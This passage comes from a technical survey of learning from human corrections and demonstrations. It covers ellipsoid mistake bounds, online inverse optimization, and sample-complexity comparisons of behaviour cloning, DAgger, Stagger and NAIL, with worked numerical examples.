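2. In each task, plan the best policy for c + R.
3. If the person accepts the policy, change nothing.
4. If the person demonstrates a better one, cut the ellipsoid in half through c and draw the smallest new ellipsoid around the half that agrees with the demonstration.

To see which half agrees, write x* for the demonstrated policy and x for the agent's. The person objected, so (θ* + R)·(x* − x) > ε. The agent had picked the best policy for its own guess, so (c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0. Subtracting the second inequality from the first removes R:

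(θ* − c)·(x* − x) > ε

The true θ* therefore lies on the side of c that x* − x points towards. It is also some distance from the cut, so no cut removes a candidate that is within ε/2 of θ* in every state.

The count of mistakes follows from the volume. A known result about ellipsoids guarantees that each cut multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, and because the neighbourhood of θ* always survives, the volume can never fall below that of a ball of radius ε/4. Dividing the total shrinkage by the shrinkage per mistake gives

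number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d+1) · ln(4√d/ε)

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the first factor is 220 and the logarithm is about 4.84, so the agent makes at most about 1,065 mistakes, however many tasks it faces. Each mistake is guaranteed to remove only about 4.4% of the volume. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the limit only to about 1,570, but doubling d to 20 roughly quadruples it.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, d can be the number of features instead of the number of states. The proof then divides every policy's feature totals by d to keep them in range, so the tolerance shrinks by the same factor. With ten features, a tolerance of 0.1 on the original scale again gives a limit of about 1,570.

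### How many of these mistakes are unavoidable

An adversary can force any algorithm to make some mistakes. It offers two options, one worth 0 and the other worth θ*(j) + R(j) for a single state j. It sets R so that, given everything the agent has learned, the second option is equally likely to be worth more or less than 0, and the agent can only guess. Each answer halves the range of possible values of θ*(j), so the adversary can do this about log₂(1/ε) times for each of the d states before the remaining uncertainty is too small to matter. The number of mistakes is therefore at least of order d·log(1/ε). This matches the number of separate answers in the binary search, but here the answers arrive one at a time.

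For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the proof forces only about five mistakes, far below 1,065. Later work suggests that most of the gap comes from the ellipsoid. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) studies questions with several acceptable answers, of which the expert shows only one, as happens when developers fine-tune a language model on sample answers. The data its learner needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards. In the online version, which *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) applies to generating text, the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes with N candidates. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) extends the method to continuous rewards by covering them with a fine grid. At a single level of accuracy, the extended method works as follows.

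1. Give every grid point an equal weight, with a total of 1. A grid point approves a policy that falls at most ε/2 short of the best under that reward.
2. In each task, choose the policy with the most approving weight.
3. After a demonstration, delete every grid point that does not approve it. Double the weight of those that approve the demonstration but not the agent's own policy.

The total weight can't rise, because the agent's policy had at least as much approval as the demonstrated one, so the deletions remove at least as much weight as the doublings add. A grid point very close to θ* always survives, and its weight doubles at every mistake. That weight starts at 1/N and can't exceed 1, so the agent can make at most log₂ N mistakes. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, forty grid values per state are enough, and the limit drops from 1,065 mistakes to 53, which is of the same order as the lower bound.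 However, the method needs far more computation, because the agent has to evaluate all 40¹⁰ grid points (about 10¹⁶) in every task.

### When the person shows a single run

So far, each demonstration has revealed exactly how much time the best policy spends in every state. A person would more naturally show a single run, and Amin and colleagues change the protocol in two ways to allow this. First, the person judges each action instead of the total reward of the agent's run, which depends partly on luck. The person objects if an action would lose more than ε even with perfect play afterwards. Second, the person demonstrates from the state where the error occurred, because a run from the usual starting point might never reach that state.

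One run is still a noisy sample of the best policy. The agent therefore waits for a batch of mistakes, averages the demonstrations, and only then makes a cut. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes is at most of order

(d²/ε²) · log(d/(δε))

The new factor 1/ε² is 100 when ε is 0.1, before any constants. Accuracy now accounts for much of the expert input required, whereas it added very little with complete demonstrations.

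### Counting demonstrations and counting supervision

The limit of 1,065 applies only to demonstrations. The person would give at most 1,065 over a million tasks, but would also have to give a million verdicts. The theorem also doesn't limit when the last mistake can come. If the same task keeps returning, the agent copies the first demonstration and makes no more mistakes on it, but it learns nothing about other tasks and may make a mistake on an unfamiliar one years later.

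Amin and colleagues defend this burden by arguing that the person only has to give a yes-or-no verdict. That is easy when one look is enough, as with a badly parked car. In general, though, the right verdict depends on how well the best possible policy would do, and a person who could always work that out would be close to solving the task. In the single-run version, the person has to judge every action, so a run of 100 steps can require 100 verdicts.

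If the person misses a mistake, the ellipsoid does not change and the limit on demonstrations still holds, but the loss remains. If the person objects to a policy that was good enough, an optimal demonstration will not remove θ*. It can remove candidates close to θ*, though, and the proof relies on keeping them, so a person who objects too readily may have to give more than 1,065 demonstrations.

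The paper also argues that a shortfall the person does not notice should not count as a mistake. This is reasonable for matters of taste, such as a preference for quiet roads. It is much less convincing for damage that appears after the task is over and that the person would have objected to if they had seen it.

Supervision can end once the agent has identified θ*. If no possible task could produce another mistake, the agent's guess is provably within ε of θ* in every state, but an agent with no control over its tasks cannot bring this about. In an intermediate case, where the environment is fixed and the agent chooses only R, on the order of d²·log(d/ε) tasks are enough, provided the available policies differ sufficiently. If every policy spends the same time in some state, the agent may never learn what that state is worth. A guaranteed end to supervision therefore depends on giving the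 agent some control over its tasks. Until then, the attention required from the person, which later studies measure directly, grows with the number of tasks.

### Learning from choices the person makes anyway

A learner can do without the verdicts if it observes what the person does in every round. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a navigation service that recommends a route and then sees which one the user takes. Each trip provides a demonstration but takes the user no extra effort, because they were going to drive anyway. The aim is to limit the total of all shortfalls, large and small, instead of the number above ε.

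Their best limits either grew slowly with the number of rounds or were exponential in d. In 2026 a run of results removed both problems. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, proved a limit of order d for any number of rounds, with about d² arithmetic operations and one planning step per round. An automated system built on the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro found their main result from a single prompt. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, then reached 13√d with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, and no method can do better than order √d. For d = 10 the total shortfall stays below about 41 for ever, so fewer than 410 rounds can cost more than 0.1 each. (These figures assume that the weights, and each option's features, form vectors of length at most 1, so they aren't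 directly comparable with the 1,065.)

Sakaue (2026) notes in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* that a finite total can still include infinitely many tiny shortfalls. Kitaoka (2026) proves in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* that the number of mistakes, including tiny ones, is finite when the options come from an integer programming problem, such as choosing whole items to pack, and the best option is always unique.

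These methods also tolerate the person's errors better than the ellipsoid method does. A bad demonstration can make the ellipsoid method permanently exclude θ*. The method of Gupta's team never rules anything out. It keeps a single estimate and moves it towards each choice the person makes, taking longer steps in directions it has explored less. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, 2026) extends this approach to people who choose imperfectly. If their choices fall short of the best by D in total, the learner's shortfall relative to those choices is of order √d + d^(1/4)·√D, so quadrupling D only doubles the second term.

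The person's choices can even be far from optimal. Cai and colleagues require only that each choice be at least as good as the learner's recommendation, and they measure the learner's shortfall against that choice. The learner may therefore end up no better than the person. The guarantee doesn't extend to the best available option, because slight improvements can reveal too little about what the person would like most. Gollapudi and colleagues show this in a variant where the learner offers two suggestions and the person picks something at least as good as both. They construct a case with exponentially many options in which the loss against the best one grows in proportion to the number of rounds until that number is exponential in d.

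### Shrinking uncertainty or guarding against it

Corrections and fixed expert policies lead to different behaviour where the reward is still unknown. The maxmin learner of Huang and colleagues went round unfamiliar terrain because the terrain's weight could be as low as −1. An ellipsoid agent starts with a guess of 0 for every weight, so it would rate the same terrain above familiar kinds that carry a penalty, and would walk across it. The person demonstrates another way round if the terrain is lava, but doesn't object if it is harmless, in which case the agent avoids an unnecessary detour.

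The agent can act this boldly only because someone is there to object, and the theorem limits the number of mistakes but not the damage each one does. That damage depends a lot on when the person objects. In the original protocol, the person judges a proposed policy, which in principle need never be carried out, while in the single-run version the person objects only after the agent has acted.

An agent can also use corrections while they last and caution afterwards. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, consider a robot arm carrying coffee. The person pushes it away from a laptop, and because a table is nearby, the new path happens to avoid the table as well. The usual update rule is

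new weights = old weights + α · (features of the corrected path − features of the original path)

where α is a fixed step size. The robot would conclude that the person dislikes both objects. Losey and O'Malley replace α with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements, which also keeps track of how uncertain each weight is. The robot can then be sure about the laptop and unsure about the table. While the person is available, it chooses starting positions where a correction would tell it most about the table. Once the corrections stop, it takes its best estimate together with weights one standard deviation away in each direction, and plans for the worst of them.

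In simulations with 48 layouts, the filter learned faster than the fixed step size, even though the simulated person corrected only one point of each path. The cautious stage has no guarantee like that of the maxmin method. To save computation, the robot finds the best path for each set of weights, then follows whichever of these paths scores lowest under its own weights. That path could score even lower under one of the other sets.

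### Corrections that mislead

The theorems assume that each correction fully expresses what the person prefers, but a push on a robot's arm often doesn't. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet patch on a table. The person can move only one arm at a time. Pushing the nearer arm away from the water also brings the arms together, so a robot that interprets this push in isolation infers that the person wants the bag squeezed.

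The method scores the whole sequence of pushes together. It favours reward weights under which the paths after each push are good, usually counting later paths more. It also subtracts a penalty for the person's effort, because people don't make pushes they consider unnecessary. In online and in-person experiments, the method learned people's objectives better than one that treated each push separately and one that used only the final path.

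A harder problem arises when the person cares about something the robot has no feature for. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the example of a person who keeps pushing a robot's arm down so that it carries cups close to the table. If distance from the table is not among the features, an ordinary learner credits the push to whichever feature happened to change. Bobu's team assume that the probability of a correction u is proportional to

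exp(−β · cost of u under θ)

where β measures how closely people's actions follow the robot's model of them. At β = 0 the actions look random, and at very large β they look perfectly rational. The robot estimates β together with the weights. If no weights explain the push well, β comes out low, and the robot gives the push little influence on what it learns.

The ellipsoid method has no such safeguard, since its proof assumes that θ* is among the candidates. If the reward depends only on the state, giving every state its own value would avoid missing features, but d would then be the number of states. On a 128×128 grid with ε = 0.1, the limit on mistakes rises to about 4.6 billion. A short list of features keeps the number of corrections manageable, but the list may be incomplete.

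A low β can tell the designer that a feature is missing from the robot's list, but not which one. Bobu and colleagues concede that a robot with many features may find a passable explanation for almost any single push, and so mistake a missing feature for a clumsy push. They propose collecting more pushes, because one set of weights can explain a few by coincidence but will eventually fail to explain them all. The same test works on recorded demonstrations, but a robot with only a few recordings can't obtain the extra one that would show a feature is missing.

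## Proofs about imitation: how many expert actions each kind of access needs

Behaviour cloning and DAgger copy the expert's actions directly, without a planner or a list of features, so the main question for them is how many actions the expert has to supply. From 2010 the accepted theory was that cloning needs many more expert actions than DAgger when runs are long. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under common assumptions, cloning needs no more recorded runs than DAgger needs annotated ones. Li and Zhang then found an advantage for interaction when they counted single annotated states instead of whole runs.

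### Why a clone's loss can grow with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a clone's errors compound, so the upper bound on its suboptimality grows with the square of the horizon. To keep the argument short, suppose both policies are deterministic and each step's reward is between 0 and 1. Let ε be the clone's average error rate per step on the expert's own runs.

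1. Start the clone and the expert in the same state with the same gusts. Their runs are identical until the first step at which they choose different actions.
2. The chance of at least one disagreement in H steps is at most Hε.
3. After a disagreement the clone may lose all the remaining reward, which is at most H.

Multiplying the chance by the loss gives

suboptimality ≤ Hε · H = H²ε

Some tasks do behave like this. One example is a road so narrow that any wrong turn puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the run. A clone that steers wrongly once in 1,000 steps loses about 5 units of reward in a run of 100 steps and about 19 in a run of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. Ross and colleagues cite a similar example by Kääriäinen about predicting a sequence item by item. A predictor that errs once in 1,000 items when it sees the correct previous item makes about 4.7 mistakes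 in 100 items when it has to rely on its own previous outputs, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

### DAgger's bound

For DAgger, let ε be the error rate on the states that the learner itself visits. To see what an error costs, consider a driver who lets the learner drive the first t steps and the expert drive the rest. With t = 0 this is the expert, and with t = H it is the learner. Raising t by one hands a single step to the learner, with the expert in control afterwards. If the learner's action at that step is wrong, the loss is at most the recoverability μ. Adding up all H handovers gives

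suboptimality ≤ μHε

With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the limit is 0.1 on the toy road with a soft verge, where μ = 1. If the verge is a ditch and μ = 99, the limit is 9.9, almost the same as the clone's limit of 10. In this theory, interaction therefore helps only if the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes.

The proof must also show that DAgger finds a policy with a low error rate on its own states, which change whenever the policy does. Ross and colleagues treat the training rounds as a game in which the learner chooses a policy before seeing the states it will be tested on. "No-regret" methods for such games have an average loss that approaches, over many rounds, that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. If the average is low, at least one of the policies must have done well on the states it reached itself. The proof requires on the order of μH rounds, apart from logarithmic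 factors, if each round contains unlimited runs, and on the order of μ²H² rounds if each contains only a few.

The ε in DAgger's guarantee is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected, including states that only weak early policies reached. This error may well be higher than a clone's error on the expert's own runs, so H²ε and μHε are directly comparable only when the two error rates are similar.

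### The first experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person supplied the steering. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. The learner was a linear controller that set the steering five times a second from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. It trained for 20 rounds, each with one lap of about 1,000 labelled images.

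Cloning did not improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were very similar and contained few recoveries. DAgger's controller almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never after fifteen. SMILe, an earlier interactive method from Ross and Bagnell, gradually replaces the expert with a random mixture of learned policies. Its controller still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

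In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so its recordings contained no examples of getting past an obstacle from right beside it, and the clone often got stuck there. DAgger's learner also got stuck at first, but the expert then labelled those positions with the actions it would take. With the expert in control only in the first round, the learner covered an average distance of 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long after 20 rounds of 5,000 labelled states each. When the expert's share of control halved every round instead, the average was slightly higher, at 3,030, possibly because the expert's occasional actions freed Mario and led to more varied states.

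The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition. The learner reads a word letter by letter and uses only its guess for the previous letter to help with the next, so errors can't compound much. Ordinary supervised training got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger got 85.5%, while a recogniser that ignored the previous letter got 82%.

The two games show how a clone fails in states that the expert avoids. They are weaker evidence that a clone's error grows with the square of the horizon, since neither experiment varied the length of the runs. A linear controller probably can't match a human driver's actions exactly, which is an important exception to the newer theory.

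### Cloning without the square

The newer analysis measures disagreement per run instead of per step. For a deterministic expert and a deterministic candidate policy, let ρ be the chance that they disagree at least once in a run. This chance is the same whichever policy chooses the actions, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. The difference between the states the expert and the candidate visit, which causes the compounding problem, therefore has no effect on ρ. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, the candidate's suboptimality is at most R·ρ.

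The recordings limit how large ρ can be. A candidate agrees with all n recorded runs with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ρn). Let Π be the set of candidates and |Π| their number. The chance that any candidate with ρ above log(|Π|/δ)/n survives all the recordings is then at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, a clone that fits the recordings perfectly thus satisfies

suboptimality ≤ R · log(|Π|/δ) / n

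On the toy road, three actions at each of seven positions make 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies, with a natural logarithm of about 7.7. For R = 100 and δ = 0.05, about 1,070 recorded runs are enough to guarantee a loss of at most 1. The horizon H affects the limit on the loss only through R. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = H and the limit grows in proportion to H. If a run earns only a single point for reaching its destination, the limit doesn't depend on H.

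The older argument gets H² by combining two worst cases that can't occur together when the clone fits the recordings perfectly. The clone's error rate per step can reach log|Π|/n only if it errs at nearly every step of a few runs. But an error rate of ε can spoil a fraction Hε of the runs only if the errors are spread out, with about one in each spoiled run. Foster and colleagues point out that each half of the old argument is tight on its own, which may explain why the combined result lasted so long.

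A perfect fit is a lot to ask of a neural network, and this is one reason for using the logarithmic loss. Minimising this loss picks the policy under which the complete recorded runs were most probable. Foster and colleagues prove that the resulting clone has

suboptimality ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

If training misses the best possible log loss by e per run, the limit rises only on the order of R·e. If a clone is instead trained to minimise the number of wrong actions and misses the best error rate by e, it can lose on the order of RH·e. This comparison slightly favours the log loss, because its shortfall is a total over the whole run while the error rate is an average per step. More practically, the log loss also works for experts who act partly at random, although the limits are then higher.

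### Why interaction cannot improve on this in general

No method can do much better in every environment, even one that can query the expert throughout training. Foster and colleagues prove this using an environment with two states, two actions and two candidate policies. For example, suppose that one run in n takes place entirely in fog, and that the expert always uses the same headlight setting in fog, either dipped or full. The learner doesn't know which, and each step with the wrong setting adds 1 to its loss.

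With n training runs, the chance that none is foggy is about 37%. The learner then has to guess, and a wrong guess loses H in one future run out of n, so its expected loss is of order H/n. An interactive learner does no better, because it can't make fog appear. Mistakes are easy to correct here (μ = 1), so the earlier theory would have suggested a clear advantage for DAgger.

Asking the expert during training can still help in some environments. Foster and colleagues add a state that the expert never visits, but where its action would reveal which of the two policies it follows. In the fog example, this could be a tunnel off the expert's route where the same headlight rule applies. A learner that deliberately drives there and asks can identify the expert's policy in a few runs, however rare fog is. Offline recordings never show the tunnel, and DAgger doesn't benefit either, because it only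 asks about states it reaches while imitating the expert.

### What the assumptions contribute

The result depends heavily on using the same policy at every time step. A neural network normally does this because one set of weights produces all the actions, so log|Π| need not grow with the horizon. If the learner has to find a separate rule for each of 100 steps, log|Π| is 100 times larger, and the limit for cloning again grows with the square of the horizon. A log-loss version of DAgger avoids this because its limit adds up the complexity of each step's rule and multiplies the total by μ instead of R. The table shows the limits for the toy road with a soft verge, where H = R = 100 and μ = 1, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic terms. For cloning, n is the number of recorded runs, and for DAgger it is the number of fully annotated runs.

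| What the learner has to find | Limit for cloning | Limit for DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all steps | 769/n | 769/n |
| A separate rule for each step | 76,900/n | 769/n |

The earlier proofs of a gap between H² and μH concerned learners that use a separate rule for each step. Foster and colleagues consider learners that share one rule for all steps more important, because virtually all practical work on imitation uses them.

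Realizability, meaning that the expert's own policy is among the candidates, matters just as much. The elimination argument relies on it to ensure that at least one candidate survives every recording. A learner that can't represent the expert may err at some rate even with unlimited data, and the limit on its loss can then depend on H again. The expert also has to be deterministic for the loss to shrink in proportion to 1/n.

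### Walker2d and BeamRider

Foster and colleagues tested the predicted effect of the horizon in simulation. Their environments included Walker2d, in which a stick figure has to walk to the right by moving its joints, and BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player shoots down enemies. The experts were neural networks trained from rewards, and they were deterministic because they always took their average or most probable action. Each clone started from random weights but had the same network design as its expert, which ensured realizability. The researchers rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average was always about 1.

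For a given number of recordings, the clone's loss in Walker2d stayed roughly the same as the run length H increased from 50 to 500. In BeamRider, the loss fell slightly, and Foster and colleagues suggest this is because longer recordings contain more state–action pairs.

In two other tasks, the clone did worse as the horizon grew. It did slightly worse on longer runs of a driving game with obstacles. In a language task, where a small transformer had to close a series of brackets in the right order, its loss clearly increased with length. Longer bracket sequences require a more complex policy, so log|Π| should grow even though the network is shared across steps. The size of the expert network's weights, a rough measure of complexity, did increase with the horizon, much more for the brackets than for the driving game. This explanation is plausible, but it means that H can still affect the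 limit through the difficulty of the task.

None of these experiments included an interactive learner. They support the prediction that a clone's loss need not grow with the horizon, but they don't test whether interaction would have reduced that loss. Foster and colleagues expect interaction to help in many practical cases, but they think the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to show when.

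### Counting annotated states

In the fog example, an expert who annotates a complete foggy run gives the same answer 100 times, though one answer would have been enough. Counting runs does not capture this redundancy, so Li and Zhang count annotated states instead. They propose Stagger, a version of DAgger in which the expert annotates only one state per run. They write B for the number of candidate policies.

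1. Give every candidate the same weight.
2. Let the learner drive a complete run. At each step it draws a candidate at random, in proportion to the weights, and takes that candidate's action.
3. Pick one state from the run at random and ask the expert what to do there.
4. Multiply each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to the expert's answer, and return to step 2.
5. After N annotations, use one of the N successive versions of the learner, drawn at random for each run.

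Because of realizability, one of the candidates is the expert's own policy. It always gives the right answer probability 1, so its weight stays at 1/B. Each round multiplies the total weight by the probability that the learner gave to the right answer. The product of all these probabilities therefore can't fall below 1/B, which means that the learner's total log loss can't exceed log B. On average, its error rate on its own states is then at most about log B/N. Inserting this rate into DAgger's bound gives, apart from a term for the confidence level,

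suboptimality ≤ μH · log B / N

If an annotation costs as much as C recorded state–action pairs, the budget for N annotations would buy CN recorded pairs, or CN/H complete recordings. Cloning's limit with that many recordings is

suboptimality ≤ R · log B / (CN/H) = RH · log B / (CN)

up to a constant. Stagger has the lower limit if C is below about R/μ, the break-even price.

If H = R = 100, μ = 5, log B = 10 and N = 50,000, Stagger's limit is 5 · 100 · 10 / 50,000 = 0.1. If an annotation costs C = 4 times as much as a recorded pair, the same budget buys 200,000 recorded pairs, or 2,000 recordings, and cloning's limit is 100 · 10 / 2,000 = 0.5. The break-even price is 100/5 = 20. If mistakes were harder to correct and μ were 50, Stagger's limit would rise to 1 and the break-even price would fall to 2, so cloning would be better at C = 4.

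These figures leave out constants and compare guarantees, not actual losses. But interaction does have a real advantage in at least one case, the environment that Foster and colleagues used to argue against it. To bring the loss down to 1 there, cloning needs on the order of H recordings, containing H² state–action pairs, while Stagger needs on the order of H annotations. Interaction therefore has no advantage when counting runs, but with H = 100 it needs about a hundredth as many expert actions, so the two results are consistent. An expert could also save labels in this environment by recording only one step of each run, but would still have to carry out every run.

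### What neither count includes

In the worked example, Stagger has to complete 50,000 runs of 100 steps, or five million steps in all. Li and Zhang count neither these steps nor the expert's waiting time. The expert has to wait between runs because each answer can change the policy used in the next one, so the questions can't all be answered in one sitting. Foster and colleagues count annotated runs, which also leaves out the waiting time.

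One could account for the expert's waiting by adding its burden to C. In the example, the advantage disappears if waiting for each question burdens the expert as much as recording another 16 steps, since this raises C from 4 to 20. Waiting is almost no burden for a program, but for a person who must stay within reach for 50,000 runs, it could easily exceed those 16 steps. The formula doesn't determine how much an annotation or a minute of waiting burdens a real person, so this has to be measured with human experts.

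### Four simulated robots

Li and Zhang compared the methods on Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, four standard tasks in which a simulated body learns to move. Runs lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the experts were trained neural networks. At C = 1, Stagger often needed far fewer annotations than cloning to reach the same performance. With half as many annotations as cloning, it still matched or beat it on several tasks. The gains were smaller on Ant and Hopper, which are easier. On Walker2D, interaction still seemed worthwhile at C = 3.

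Cloning received its state–action pairs in order from consecutive runs. In the longer version of the comparison, it received a total of 2,000 pairs for Ant and Hopper and 4,000 for the other two. A clone therefore saw only about two to four full runs, in which successive states differ little, while Stagger's labels came from thousands of separate runs. Some of Stagger's advantage probably comes from this variety rather than from correcting mistakes.

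Li and Zhang also tried an interactive method, Tragger, in which the expert annotates every state of each run. They prove that it needs no more annotated runs than cloning needs recordings, up to a constant, even when mistakes are not recoverable. But for the same number of annotated states, it did much worse than Stagger on Ant and HalfCheetah, and in many cases worse than cloning. Early policies perform badly on these tasks, but their runs are rarely or never cut short, so the expert has to label many useless states. The gap was smaller on Hopper and Walker2D, where a fall ends the run. Asking about a batch of states from each run, perhaps 50, may be a reasonable compromise, and would need fewer runs and fewer interruptions of the expert than Stagger.

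### Starting from recordings and then asking

Stagger has trouble at the start, when a learner that knows nothing fails early in each run and rarely reaches the states that matter. Warm-Stagger, also by Li and Zhang, begins with recorded expert runs. It discards every candidate that disagrees with a recording and then runs Stagger on the rest. With N_off recordings and N_int annotations, its limit is of the order of the smaller of

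R · log B̃ / N_off  and  μH · log B_bc / N_int

where B_bc is the number of candidates that agree with the recordings. B̃ counts the policies one can build by using a possibly different candidate at each step. It can be as large as B^H, which would bring back a factor of H, although Li and Zhang suspect that B would do. Apart from this, having both kinds of data is never much worse than having only one.

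It can also be much better. Li and Zhang describe an agent moving along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action is fatal. Now and then the expert steps onto a safe slope and returns to the edge. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area. The expert never enters this area, and the learner can leave it only if it has learned the right action.

Recordings of the expert cover the cliff edge well but never show the rest area, so a policy cloned from them has to learn the whole slope to avoid getting stuck. Stagger's learner usually falls off the cliff before it reaches anything new. Warm-Stagger's learner first learns the edge from the recordings, then reaches the rest area and queries the expert about how to leave.

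The proof's example has 200 states on the edge, 32,000 on the slope and runs of 1,000 steps. With fewer than 200 recordings (200,000 state–action pairs), cloning has at least an even chance of losing half the reward or more. So does Stagger with up to about 16,600 annotations. Warm-Stagger has a better than even chance of matching the expert after two recordings and three annotations.

The example is built to favour the combination. The learner has at least 10,000 actions to choose from and picks one at random in any state without a label, whereas a neural network might guess correctly from similar states. In a smaller simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, cloning performed poorly even when its recordings covered 80% of the slope. Warm-Stagger still had to explore the edge when it started with 200 recorded pairs, but with 800 it learned from far fewer expert actions than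 either cloning or Stagger.

The differences were smaller on the four simulated robots. When both kinds of label cost the same, Warm-Stagger performed about as well as Stagger, except on Ant, where it did somewhat better. When an interactive annotation cost twice as much as a recorded pair, Warm-Stagger did better than both alternatives if a suitable share of the budget went to recordings. Li and Zhang tried shares of an eighth, a quarter and a half, but the theory gives no rule for choosing the share in advance.

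## Proofs for noisy experts and limited learners

The proofs that favour behaviour cloning assume that the recordings show the policy worth copying, that the learner can represent this policy, and that it can match the expert's actions exactly. In practice, experts make mistakes, a small model often can't represent a large one's policy, and no learner exactly reproduces a continuous action such as a steering angle. Interaction provably helps when the expert is noisy or the learner is small. For continuous actions, the proofs below show only that learning from recordings can fail.

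### An expert who slips

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert who errs at random. At every step the expert takes the intended action with probability 1 − η, and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution ν:

noisy expert = (1 − η) · clean expert + η · ν

The learner sees only the noisy expert but aims to earn as much reward as the clean one. If the noisy expert slips with probability η = 0.05 at each step, the chance of a 200-step run without a slip is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500.

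An expert's slips can make recordings more useful. On the toy road with a soft verge, an expert who occasionally steers the wrong way reaches position 2 and then steers back, which is the example the clone was missing. Slips do harm when a single one ruins the rest of the run. If the verge is a ditch and the car has to turn into a driveway at step 200, only about 1 recording in 28,500 shows the whole drive done correctly, including the turn. A learner that never saw the turn fails in every run, while the clean expert makes it every time.

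Sriraman and colleagues first assume that the learner knows η and ν. Plain cloning would copy the slips along with the driving, so their offline learner adds the same noise to every candidate policy and picks the one whose noisy version best explains the recordings. For deterministic policies its loss satisfies, up to a constant,

suboptimality ≤ R · (1 + η) / (1 − η)^(H+2) · log(|Π|/δ) / n

This is the limit for log-loss cloning multiplied by a factor that equals 1 when η is 0. With η = 0.05, the factor is about 3 for runs of 20 steps, 200 for 100 steps and 33,000 for 200 steps. Sriraman and colleagues also prove that no offline method can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case. The factor in their worst-case example is smaller, about 1,500 at 200 steps, but it grows at the same rate.

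### NAIL

An interactive learner can avoid the problem because it drives the car itself. Once it has learned the road, it can reach the driveway without slipping and ask the expert what to do there. The answer is wrong up to 5% of the time, but a wrong answer doesn't put the car in the ditch, and the answers from a few more runs will outweigh it. NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning) uses this idea. Like Stagger, it lets a weighted mixture of candidate policies drive and adjusts the weights using the expert's answers, but it makes two changes. First, the noisy expert gives an action for every state in the run instead of for just one. Second, the learner multiplies each candidate's weight by p^(1/H), where p is the probability that the candidate's noisy version would have given all H answers.

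NAIL also works for experts who act partly at random on purpose. Its guarantee limits the Hellinger distance D between the learner's runs and the clean expert's runs, which is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap. On average after n rounds, and up to a constant,

D ≤ H / (1 − η) · √(log|Π| / n)

The number of rounds therefore grows with the square of the horizon. For deterministic experts, a variant called NAILGUN has a limit that doesn't depend on the horizon, and it runs without the values of η or ν. It always takes the action with the highest probability under the mixture. It requires an upper limit α on the error rate and an upper limit ρ on how often the noise picks any particular action, with α(1 + ρ) < 1. This condition makes the intended action the expert's most frequent answer in every state. Without such a condition, no learner could tell a habitual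 mistake from the intended action.

For η = 0.05, the table gives the factor by which each limit multiplies the number of runs, leaving out constants. The factor multiplies R · log|Π| / (permitted loss) in the two columns for deterministic experts and log|Π| / D² in the other two. For NAILGUN, α is 0.05 and the noise is spread evenly over three steering actions.

| Steps per run | Deterministic expert, recordings | Deterministic expert, NAILGUN | Any expert, recordings | Any expert, NAIL |
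|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1.15 | 3,500 | 11,000 |
| 200 | 33,000 | 1.15 | 600,000 | 44,000 |
| 400 | 950 million | 1.15 | 17 billion | 177,000 |

At 100 steps, NAIL's limit is higher than the offline one, so its advantage depends on long runs. NAIL may also be improvable, since the corresponding lower bound grows only in proportion to H.

A person could hardly provide even the labels NAILGUN needs. On the toy road, with 2,187 policies, runs of 200 steps and a single reward of 1 for arriving, a loss of at most 0.01 takes nearly 900 annotated runs, or about 177,000 labels. At five seconds each, the labels would take roughly 245 hours. The offline limit is far higher, at around 25 million recordings.

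The noise model also fits people poorly. The proofs assume that the expert's errors are independent, so asking the same question repeatedly averages them out. But someone who misunderstands a junction will give the same wrong answer every time. The model also uses the same η for driving and labelling, although people probably make more mistakes when they label without controlling the car.

### Tests with noisy teachers

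For their experiments, Sriraman and colleagues replaced NAIL's weights with ordinary gradient training of small language models, without using η. They still separated how the student acts from what it learns. The student writes its answer greedily, always choosing its most probable next token (a word, part of a word or a digit), and the teacher gives feedback at each position. In one version the teacher supplies its own token, and in the other it scores a token drawn from the student. In standard on-policy distillation, the student instead samples the tokens of its answer at random.

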